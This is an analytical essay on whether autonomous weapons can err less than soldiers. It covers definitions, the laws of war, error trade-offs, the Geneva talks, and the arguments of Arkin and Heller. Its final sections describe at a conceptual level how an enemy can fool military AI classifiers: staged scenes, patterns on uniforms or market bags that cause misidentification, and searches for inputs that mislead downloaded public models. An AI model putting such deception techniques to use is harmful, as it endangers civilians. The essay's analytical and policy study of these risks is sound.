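# The "humans also err" argument for autonomous weapons and its critics

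## What is being compared: weapons, soldiers and the rules of war

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and destroy radars, and are now funding versions that could attack more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. Governments, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether armies should have autonomous weapons, and much of the disagreement is about how these weapons compare with people.

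According to the "humans also err" argument, an army would be right to use an imperfect autonomous weapon if it wrongly killed fewer people than the soldiers it replaced. Soldiers kill people they should have spared, sometimes by mistake when they are frightened or tired and sometimes on purpose, out of anger or revenge. A machine has no fear, fatigue or anger, so with good enough sensors and software it could do better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller have both defended versions of this argument.

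Critics seldom deny that soldiers kill comrades and civilians by mistake and also commit deliberate atrocities. Scharre (2016) grants both points in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study of how such weapons might fail. Critics object instead to the comparison between soldiers and machines. An enemy will study the machine and look for ways to fool it, so a machine that performs well in testing may not do so in war. Because identical machines share the same flaws, one fault could cause wrongful killings across a whole fleet. When a machine kills the wrong person, there may be nobody whom a court or an army can properly hold responsible. The argument also compares the machine with a soldier working alone, but the real alternative may be a human-machine team, in which software finds or proposes targets and people keep part of the decision.

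### How much a person decides

Scharre sorts weapons by what the human operator can do once the machine is running. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved ("human in the loop"). Scharre's example is the American HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radar signals. A supervised autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop"). Many warships carry a weapon of this kind, the close-in weapon system, which is a rapid-firing gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. A fully autonomous weapon also picks and attacks targets by itself, but nobody can watch it and step in soon enough to matter ("human out of the loop"). An example is the Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft with a warhead, known as a loitering munition, that searches a wide area for radar signals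 and dives on the source of one that fits.

HARM and Harpy are useful to compare because both attack radars and could, in principle, use the same sensor and software. The difference is that a person chooses which radar HARM attacks, while Harpy selects its own target.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Scharre points out that an operator who needs several seconds to notice a fault, understand it and react may have little real control over a much faster machine.

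Writers cite the American definition most, according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues' *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), but no definition is universally accepted. Lundgren and Wood argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the American one is far too broad, since it covers missile interceptors, landmines and anti-radiation missiles. HARM is an anti-radiation missile, so even the classification of this textbook semi-autonomous weapon can be disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, makes a sensible distinction. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous if it merely locks on to a target someone has already defined. By that test, HARM is semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses the radar.

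According to the same paper, once the weapon is activated, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. Software, or a mechanical trigger in crude weapons, compares those measurements with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and the weapon attacks if they match. The person who activated the weapon chose the profile, the area and the time, but will probably not know which particular object will trigger the attack, or exactly when and where.

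A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies, though its target profile is just anything heavy enough to set it off. Mines did so much harm that many states agreed to ban the anti-personnel kind, and nobody claims that a mine is more discriminating than a soldier. The "humans also err" argument therefore has to be about a particular weapon doing a particular job, not autonomous weapons as a class. The jobs these weapons do today are mostly not the ones the argument is about. The ICRC reports that armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor. A long and clean record of shooting down missiles at sea is very weak evidence that a machine can distinguish fighters from civilians.

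### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Any use of force must comply with its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the ICRC stresses that this applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become military objectives only through use. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not once it returns to carrying passengers. Because the bus has the same shape in both uses, this is a problem for a weapon that identifies targets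 by shape.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but destroying the block with forty families inside to kill the sniper would almost certainly break the rule.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to take care before and during an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

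These rules set no permitted error rate, and they don't treat all wrongful killings alike. A soldier who misidentifies and shoots a civilian despite making reasonable checks may have broken no law, but one who knowingly shoots a prisoner has committed a war crime. People who argue for autonomous weapons tend to group these cases together, though they need different remedies. Sharper sensors reduce misidentification, while a machine's lack of anger might prevent some murders.

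A soldier can apply the rules of war at the moment of firing, whereas people using an autonomous weapon have to apply them before they switch it on. On the ICRC's reading, a commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC therefore concludes that such weapons should attack only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike, and that using them against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the principle of distinction. The ICRC campaigns for a treaty, and it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins. A defender of the weapons could also say that recognising a surrender is an engineering problem that better software may solve. But if the ICRC is right, a machine's hit rate is only part of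 what matters, because the legal duties fall on the person who activated it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone choosing targets can make a false positive error, by attacking what should be spared, or a false negative error, by sparing what could lawfully be attacked. With any given sensor and software, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

A weapon might give each object a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a target, and attack when the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold means the weapon attacks fewer civilian objects but also passes over more military ones, since some of those score poorly too, perhaps because they are half hidden or badly lit. Lowering it increases attacks on both. People have thresholds too, although nobody can observe them directly.

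Suppose that 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones use a road. All the figures here are invented.

| Who chooses the targets | Military trucks attacked (of 100) | Civilian trucks attacked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 45 |
| Machine, threshold 0.9 | 60 | 9 |
| Soldiers | 70 | 18 |

How the machine compares with the soldiers depends on its threshold. At 0.9, it attacks half as many civilian trucks as they do but lets ten more military trucks through. At 0.5, the same machine attacks two and a half times as many civilian trucks as the soldiers do. A weapon that never fires kills no one wrongfully, so a claim that a weapon commits fewer wrongful killings means little without the number of lawful targets it misses at the same setting.

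The surroundings matter just as much, so an error rate measured in one place does not by itself predict casualties in another. At the 0.9 threshold the machine attacks 1 per cent of civilian trucks, and about one in eight of the trucks it attacks is civilian. On a busier road, with the same 100 military trucks among 9,900 civilian ones, the same machine would attack 99 civilian trucks and 60 military ones, so more than six in ten of the trucks it attacked would be civilian.

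Better evidence, from a second sensor or more time to look, can reduce both errors together, and engineers hope to make progress this way. The law treats the two errors differently. Sparing a lawful target is rarely a violation, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that codifies most of these rules, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But false negatives also put people at risk, because a fighter whom soldiers wrongly spare may kill them or go on to kill civilians.

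### Geneva and the national capitals

States have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the convention as a framework treaty from 1980 with five protocols, each covering a category of weapon such as blinding lasers. In 2016 its members set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's task from 2023 was to draft the "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

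The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls this description a mixed success. It depends on what a system can do, so a sensor somewhere in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because its data could be used in a strike.

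The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the draft of July. The draft prohibited use where people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The provisions the paper singles out concern the weapon's own predictability and the people using it, not whether the weapon does better than a soldier.

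Support for going further looked broad that autumn. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. But the Convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop new rules within two years. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted those rules to be legally binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The final text left the question open. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, adds that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional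 guidelines. The experts will report back in 2028. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

Until then, national governments make most of the practical decisions, through documents such as US Directive 3000.09, the source of the American definition, and through legal reviews of new weapons. Their policies and definitions differ. Britain's defence ministry used to define an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so demanding that the ministry could truthfully say it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was the purpose. British doctrine has since softened the definition, though in 2022 it repeated that the country had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. The Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare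 Command in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference met.

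## The case that machines need only do better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of the "humans also err" argument. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) proposed that autonomous weapons become acceptable once they outperform soldiers at avoiding noncombatant casualties. Arkin supports a moratorium until someone demonstrates this, and a ban if the technology cannot reduce civilian harm. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay sympathetic to this view, sets the standard at the performance of the average human soldier.

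### Why a robot might do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war, citing histories of atrocities and an army survey in which some American troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to follow the laws of war in the horror of battle, even with training. A robot would not have to be perfect to improve on soldiers' conduct, and Arkin gives six reasons why one might.

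The most persuasive reason to think robots could do better than soldiers is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may die by waiting, so he has reason to shoot early. A commander can let a robot wait, move closer and even take fire. Waiting gives the robot more evidence, and it needs no special intelligence to benefit. The advantage shrinks when the robot is guarding people, because then they bear the risk of waiting. It also depends on how an army programs the robot, and *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* concedes that another army could make firing the default in cases of doubt.

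A robot also has no fear or anger. Arkin's list of possible causes of war crimes includes revenge for dead comrades, frustration, and dehumanising names for the enemy, none of which would affect a machine. But the list also includes unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. Those are failings of commanders, who would still be in charge of the robots. An officer who needed to report more kills could get them by lowering the score at which the weapon attacks.

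Arkin thinks robots could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs and neglect whatever contradicts them. The standard example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the ship's combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing, but its operators ignored this. The case illustrates the human failing well, but it is weaker evidence for taking people out of the decision, since a crew that paid attention to its instruments might also have spared the airliner.

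Arkin's remaining reasons are that robots may have better sensors than people, such as radar that works through walls, that they can combine information from many sources faster, and that robots serving beside soldiers could report violations. These are arguments for more technology on the battlefield but not especially for autonomous weapons, since better sensors also help human gunners and an unarmed camera can record war crimes.

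Arkin has designed software to hold robots to the law. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* says it would prevent a robot from firing unless the attack satisfied all the relevant law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and where forces may shoot). The essay's example is the American attack of October 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A drone of Arkin's design would carry the coordinates of hospitals and, the essay argues, would not have fired on this one unless a person overrode it. That is plausible if the coordinates were right and the drone had an accurate fix on its own position. But engineers could fit the same software to a weapon that a person aims.

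Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, recommended robots only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and for intense wars between states, where they would be less likely to meet civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, with a human override. These limits make the proposal safer, but they also make the army survey less relevant to it. The survey comes from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and Arkin would keep robots out of counterinsurgencies. Soldiers' conduct in Iraq is weak evidence of how many civilians they would wrongly kill in the wars and missions where Arkin would use robots instead.

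Arkin thinks using robots might become a duty if they did meet the standard. *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, his guest article for IEEE Spectrum, compares them with precision-guided munitions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, has called using such munitions in cities a moral imperative because they spare civilians. Arkin argues that a robot that spared more civilians than soldiers do would deserve the same treatment, and that banning such robots before anyone has done the research could therefore lead to more deaths.

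### Heller's test

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, focuses more on the soldier's side of the comparison. In his 2023 article, he complained that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he intends. Psychologists have found that real people under stress do none of these things dependably.

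In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to three critics, Heller called legal compliance "strictly relational", meaning that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. The weapon does not have to meet a fixed error rate, and it may pass in one setting and fail in another. Heller expects that machines may outdo soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but that they may take decades to do so in close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so. Heller always places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

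Arkin judges an attacker by how many civilians it kills and injures, whereas Heller judges it by how well it complies with the law, which permits some civilian deaths. A machine that obeyed the law as well as soldiers do, but found and attacked far more lawful targets near civilians, could pass Heller's test and fail Arkin's. Heller acknowledges assuming that better compliance is the best way to reduce civilian casualties, and says this is not self-evident because IHL authorises as much violence as it restrains.

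Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* (2022) proposes a research programme for comparing machines with soldiers. For each rule of IHL, researchers would list the mental tasks an attacker must complete to obey it. They would assess how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which one would do better than the other.

Their simpler example is a civilian truck carrying building supplies through an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is building supplies for civilian use and not, say, ammunition. In the harder example, a group of women are cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise that they wear ordinary clothes with no military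 sign, that they are cutting grass and not digging positions, and that the sickles are not rifles. American soldiers in Afghanistan faced this situation and mistook the women for men and the sickles for guns, killing one person and injuring four.

Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine would escape several of the likely causes of such mistakes. It would not be tired or frightened, and holding a gun would not make it more likely to see guns, as tended to happen to people in one experiment. They judge that machines are already strong at observation and improving fast at recognition, but still lag behind humans in judgement. They call the comparison impressionistic and say that nobody can yet tell whether machines or soldiers would do better. The truck example also shows how quickly recognition can lead to a question of judgement. Bags of cement look the same whether they are going to a school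 or a bunker, so a better camera would not settle the last of the four tasks.

Like Arkin, Trabucco and Heller think success would create a duty, though a legal one. They infer from the rule on feasible precautions that a state that owned a weapon more likely than its soldiers to obey the law would have to use it. Because the rule requires only what is feasible, commanders could sometimes do without the weapon, for example when it is needed elsewhere. Within that limit, the inference is sound.

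### How much of the law is object recognition

Critics often say that a machine cannot obey the principle of distinction because it cannot understand what people intend. Heller replies that the law mostly doesn't depend on intentions. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, so attacking one lawfully requires only recognising the uniform. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and many of the acts that count, such as shooting at troops or carrying ammunition to the front line, are visible.

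Heller treats surrender in the same way. A soldier who secretly wants to give up remains a target, while one who raises his hands or waves a white flag is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. On this view, recognising surrender means recognising a short list of actions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow disagrees, because the signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. The official commentary that Heller relies on only partly supports his view. It describes outward acts but introduces them with the words "in general", which suggests examples more than a complete list. Wounded soldiers are an even harder case, since a person too badly hurt to fight may make no signal at all.

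Heller concedes that some cases require human understanding, and discusses one that Human Rights Watch devised. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. If the guns look like toys, Heller thinks a machine would recognise them at least as well as a soldier. If she shouts something like "put your toys down", translation software could interpret her words. But if the guns look real and her words are ambiguous, Heller accepts that a person would be better at seeing that the children are playing and that their mother fears a terrible misunderstanding.

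Heller then considers a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours, has just seen a friend killed, and meets two fifteen-year-olds in the middle of a battle. The recruit will probably misjudge the situation, because people don't always use the abilities they have. This is a fair correction to the critics' ideal soldier, but it doesn't show that machines do any better. If the machine cannot recognise play at all, even a soldier who recognises it one time in five does better. Arkin's point about self-protection is a stronger reply, because a machine that doesn't understand the scene can still hold its fire until someone shoots.

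Proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, is harder for machines. Armed forces already have methods for estimating the harm, and Heller thinks programmers could build these into a weapon. Heller admits that military advantage is much harder to assess, and that no formula can always compare, say, a wrecked power supply with one destroyed tank. But Heller again responds that soldiers struggle with these judgements too, and that armies simply assume soldiers can make them. The problem hardly arises where there are few or no civilians, as in an attack on a submarine.

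Trabucco and Heller suggest limiting a machine to unquestionably lawful categories of target in situations it cannot handle. This is close to the position of the ICRC, which wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The main remaining disagreement is over targeting people, which the ICRC would forbid entirely. Heller would allow attacks on uniformed soldiers once machines could recognise uniforms and surrender as well as humans do.

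### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this.

1. In a given kind of combat situation, soldiers wrongly attack protected people and objects at some rate, *x*. (Empirical)
2. In the same kind of situation, an autonomous weapon can do the same military job with a rate of wrongful attack below *x*. (Empirical)
3. The weapon will keep this lead in battle, and not only in tests. (Empirical)
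4. If the army doesn't use the weapon, it will send soldiers working without it. (Empirical)
5. Having the weapon will not lead the army to attack, or its government to go to war, so much more often that wrongful deaths rise overall. (Empirical)
6. When an army has two ways of doing a job, it may choose the one that wrongfully kills fewer people, and no other moral consideration outweighs this. (Moral)
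7. Therefore the army may use the weapon in that kind of situation. (Conclusion)

Arkin's moral imperative needs a stronger version of the sixth premise, that the army must choose the less deadly option. A machine that only equalled soldiers would pass Heller's test, so a slightly weaker version of the second premise is enough there.

Defenders focus mostly on the first two premises. The second includes the military job so that a weapon cannot satisfy it merely by attacking less. Arkin hopes to save civilians, "ideally" without eroding mission performance, which leaves open how much performance an army should give up.

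The fifth premise deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill four civilians in every 100 attacks and machines kill two. If machines are so cheap and safe for the army using them that it makes 300 attacks instead of 100, it wrongly kills six civilians instead of four, even though each attack is half as dangerous to civilians.

Heller calls a related worry the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. Voters in democracies turn against wars when their own soldiers or foreign civilians die, so weapons that reduced both kinds of death could make wars more common. Heller answers that every weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger has this effect, from high-altitude bombers to sniper rifles, and that a ban would leave soldiers to die in order to discourage their leaders from going to war. The first point shows that autonomous weapons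 are not unusual in this respect, but not that the total number of wrongful deaths would fall. Heller seems to accept this, and ends the article by calling the conflict between making war more humane and ending it a tragedy.

The sixth premise is the only moral one, and no test of a weapon could establish it. Some philosophers reject it, including Alex Leveringhaus, who opposes even a technologically perfect killer robot that could fully comply with the law. Heller says such a view cannot be rebutted and would prohibit the weapons even if they reduced civilian deaths. Sparrow, who also opposes the weapons, grants that fewer noncombatant deaths would establish a "strong consequentialist case" for using them. The premise is plausible when the machine is much better than soldiers, but harder to accept when it is only slightly better, because even a modest objection of another kind could then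 outweigh the gain.

The premise also counts every wrongful death the same. An army could replace soldiers who commit a few murders and make many mistakes with machines that commit no murders and make nearly as many mistakes. Fewer civilians would die, but most of the wrongful deaths would still occur. Heller asks whether the kind of error matters to a dead civilian. It doesn't, but the difference between murder and mistake matters to an army deciding what to fix, because disciplining soldiers might prevent the murders more cheaply than replacing them with machines.

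### Governments and companies

The United States has brought a version of the argument to the Geneva talks. In March 2018 it submitted a working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which draws on what states already do to identify potential benefits. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the American position rests on examples of earlier "autonomy-related" technologies that helped protect civilians. Another US working paper, from 2019, claimed that the new technologies could strengthen implementation of IHL by reducing the risk of civilian casualties, making it easier to investigate possible violations, and automatically generating information on unexploded munitions.

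American diplomats repeated the case in September 2020. In one statement, the United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), they said that taking the opportunities technology offers can be as important as minimising its risks. In another, the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), they suggested that the Geneva experts catalogue ways to protect civilians, and listed five:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
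- better awareness of where civilians are
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

A weapon is autonomous only if it selects and engages targets automatically. A shell that disarms itself after missing, or a map that shows a gunner where civilians are sheltering, can save lives while a person picks every target. The American examples are therefore good evidence that military technology can protect civilians, but much weaker evidence that a machine would choose targets better than a soldier. The last item on the list is close to Arkin's point about self-protection, but a remotely controlled vehicle would offer the same benefit because its operator is also out of danger.

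Companies that sell autonomous weapons have a financial reason to predict that the weapons will outperform soldiers. Heller's critics Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic made this point, and Heller agrees that optimistic forecasts almost always come from private actors with a direct financial interest. Heller adds that states must not delegate their legal duty to review new weapons to companies. A financial interest is a reason to want test results from someone who isn't selling the weapon, though it doesn't make a forecast false.

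Some of Heller's evidence concerns commercial products. Heller cites a system from Malong Technologies, a Chinese company, that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a security product from Patriot One that checks people passing through doorways and turnstiles and can identify the type of weapon someone is carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. These results show that machines can recognise objects well in orderly conditions, but neither result came from a test of recognising fighters through smoke, at a distance or behind cover.

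### A forecast that could be wrong

Neither Arkin nor Heller claims that autonomous weapons already obey the law better than soldiers in general. Arkin wrote that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed, and listed problems still to solve, including how to tell combatants from noncombatants and how to turn the law into something a machine can apply. The immediate objection is that people would be accepting a weapon because of what its successors might do. Schwarz and Renic think the promises are overstated and expect incomplete and incorrect data to make the systems brittle.

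Heller replies that the belief in better machines is a prediction that could prove wrong, not a premise, and promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never comply better than soldiers. Heller accuses the critics of holding a view no evidence could change, because they assume that people are inherently superior. Heller grants that optimism about machines may rest on faith, but thinks the critics' optimism about people does too. Heller also thinks the odds favour machines, since engineers keep improving them while psychologists have found no good way to remove bias from soldiers' decisions in combat.

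The reply is only partly convincing. A prediction that machines will do better "one day" has no deadline, so a weapon that failed its tests in 2030 would not refute it. Heller's narrower claim about air and sea combat in the near future is easier to check, and would be easier still with a date and a measure. But Heller's rule for using the weapons doesn't depend on the forecast. If the state bears the burden of proof and no machine ever passes, no state may use one. The forecast matters instead for deciding whether to ban the weapons now or let research continue.

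To meet the burden of proof, a state needs an error rate for soldiers as well as for machines. Another of Heller's critics, the lawyer Marta Bo, points out that there are few statistics on human targeting errors. Heller answers that psychologists have studied relevant decisions in experiments, and that there are extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. Both are useful, but experiments only approximate combat, and records of hits and misses don't show whether soldiers aimed at the right person. If nobody can estimate the human error rate in a particular situation, a state can't show that its machine matches it, and by Heller's own rule would have to keep the weapon out of that situation.

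Someone also has to decide whether the proof is good enough. Heller favours what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before a mission, people would choose a lawful type of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers can. They could take time to think calmly, which soldiers in battle cannot. But the state that wants the weapon would also certify it. Additional Protocol I already requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but according to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, only a few have certified that they do so regularly, and some reviews are perfunctory.

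Bo also doubts the tests themselves, because an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not indicate how the same system will perform in new circumstances. Heller answers that no army can train soldiers for every circumstance either. Machines can be trained in far more situations because they don't need food or sleep, and their training doesn't have to reproduce the fear of death, which no exercise can safely give a soldier. That is an advantage if the training resembles the war, which depends partly on what the enemy does.

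## The case that an enemy can overturn a better average

A weapon that errs less often than soldiers in tests may err more often in battle, where an enemy is trying to make it err. Critics who make this point can accept that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers under ordinary conditions. They dispute the argument's third premise, that the weapon will still make fewer mistakes outside the test range.

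Scharre contrasts autonomous weapons with nuclear power plants and spacecraft, which are also complicated and dangerous. Everyone who works with a power plant wants it to run safely, and no enemy is trying to sabotage it, whereas a weapon exists because there is an enemy. A machine's lower error rate is a good reason to trust it if its future errors will arise in much the same way as its past ones. That is a fair assumption about a power plant but a poor one about a weapon.

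### What an error rate averages over

An error rate is an average over a set of situations. Suppose a weapon meets *n* kinds of situation. If *f*ᵢ is the share of its encounters that belong to kind *i*, and *e*ᵢ is its chance of erring in an encounter of that kind, then

error rate = *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*e*ₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Engineers can estimate each *e* on a test range. The shares depend on where and when the army fights, and the enemy partly chooses them. It can't change the weather, but it can decide how many of its trucks to disguise and how many dummies to build.

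In the following example, all the figures are invented. An error is an attack on someone or something that the attacker should have spared. In an ordinary encounter the enemy has done nothing to mislead the attacker, and in a staged one it has arranged the scene to cause an error. Soldiers err in 4 per cent of ordinary encounters and 12 per cent of staged ones. The machine errs in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters and 60 per cent of staged ones. If a share *q* of all encounters is staged, the error rates in percentage points are

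soldiers: 4(1 − *q*) + 12*q* = 4 + 8*q*

machine: 1(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 1 + 59*q*

| Share of encounters staged | Soldiers' error rate | Machine's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 5.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 30.5% |

The two error rates are equal when 51*q* = 3, so the machine errs less often than the soldiers only while *q*, the share of encounters the enemy stages, is below about 5.9 per cent, or one in seventeen. If the enemy stages one encounter in five, the machine errs more than twice as often as they do.

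The break-even share is the machine's lead in ordinary encounters divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit in staged ones, here 3 / (3 + 48), or 5.9 per cent. Making the machine perfect in ordinary encounters would raise the break-even share only to 7.7 per cent, while halving its error rate in staged encounters, to 30 per cent, would raise the share to 14.3 per cent. A developer who measures progress only by tests of ordinary encounters could therefore spend years on the less useful improvement.

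*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes a similar calculation for real software. It reproduces a comparison between an ordinary image-recognition program and one trained to resist doctored pictures. The resistant program made more mistakes on normal pictures and fewer on doctored ones, much like the soldiers in the example. It was the better choice only if attackers using one particular method were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. But that figure depended on how good the attack was. In the same month, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) described a stronger attack that cut the resistant program's accuracy to 0.6 per cent. The machine's 60 per cent in the example is open to the same doubt, because testers can test it only against tricks they have thought of.

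A low average error rate does not make the remaining errors hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker uses unaltered inputs that the software happens to get wrong. They also cite a study of an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the software erred on fewer than one input in 100 million. The machine's 1 per cent of ordinary errors might all involve, say, people carrying long tools at dusk. An enemy who noticed this could recreate those conditions repeatedly.

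### Why the enemy would stage more encounters

Staging an encounter raises the chance of an error by 8 percentage points against soldiers and by 59 against the machine. If a ruse costs the same in both cases, the enemy causes about seven times as many extra errors for the same money when it targets machines. It therefore has reason to stage more encounters once machines replace the soldiers, and a comparison that uses the same *q* for both understates the machine's errors. Suppose the enemy stages 2 per cent of encounters against soldiers but 10 per cent against machines. The soldiers then err 4.2 per cent of the time and the machines 6.9 per cent. An estimate based on how often soldiers met deception in earlier wars would have missed this increase in staging.

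The strategist Edward Luttwak thinks all strategy has to account for an enemy's reactions because it works against "live, reacting people". In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, Luttwak (2002) contrasted war with business. A company with a good product can usually do better by selling more of it, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula provokes reactions that eventually defeat it. Luttwak imagined an anti-tank weapon that no countermeasure could stop, and concluded that enemies would stop using tanks. *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review of the book on Defense.info, argues that new technology gives an advantage only briefly before somebody counters it, while less remarkable equipment stays modestly useful for longer. This is too strong as a general rule, since radar has remained valuable through decades of jamming, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a machine's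 first results will last.

An enemy may find some weaknesses easy to study in advance. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect the search for flaws in military AI to become "a permanent feature of military strategy". They point out that developers often adapt large public models, and that an enemy can download the same models and look for inputs that mislead them.

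*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal analysis of countermeasures against military AI, discusses how an enemy may try to hide its own forces or provoke attacks on the wrong targets. To hide its troops, an enemy might sew a pattern on their uniforms that stops the weapon from recognising them as soldiers. It might also cause a weapon designed to avoid excessive harm to detect dozens of civilians who aren't there and cancel a lawful attack.

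Hiding produces false negatives, which the error rates above don't include, but it can still lead to civilian deaths. An army whose weapon keeps missing disguised military trucks will be tempted to lower the score at which the weapon attacks, and the weapon will then hit more civilian trucks as well.

An enemy's reasons for provoking wrongful attacks are less obvious, especially if its own civilians might die. Kwik's reasons include that the weapon might hit the troops of the side using it, or that the enemy might not care what it hits as long as that side wastes ammunition. In Kwik's historical example, Britain fed Germany false intelligence in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Britain presumably wanted to protect its military sites.

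An enemy might also want civilians to die because of the outrage that would follow. In Kwik's imagined case, the enemy hands out bags at a market, and the pattern on them makes a guard turret fire on villagers. The army might then have to withdraw a fleet of weapons that otherwise worked well. An excellent average would be little protection against this tactic, because one massacre may be enough to force the withdrawal.

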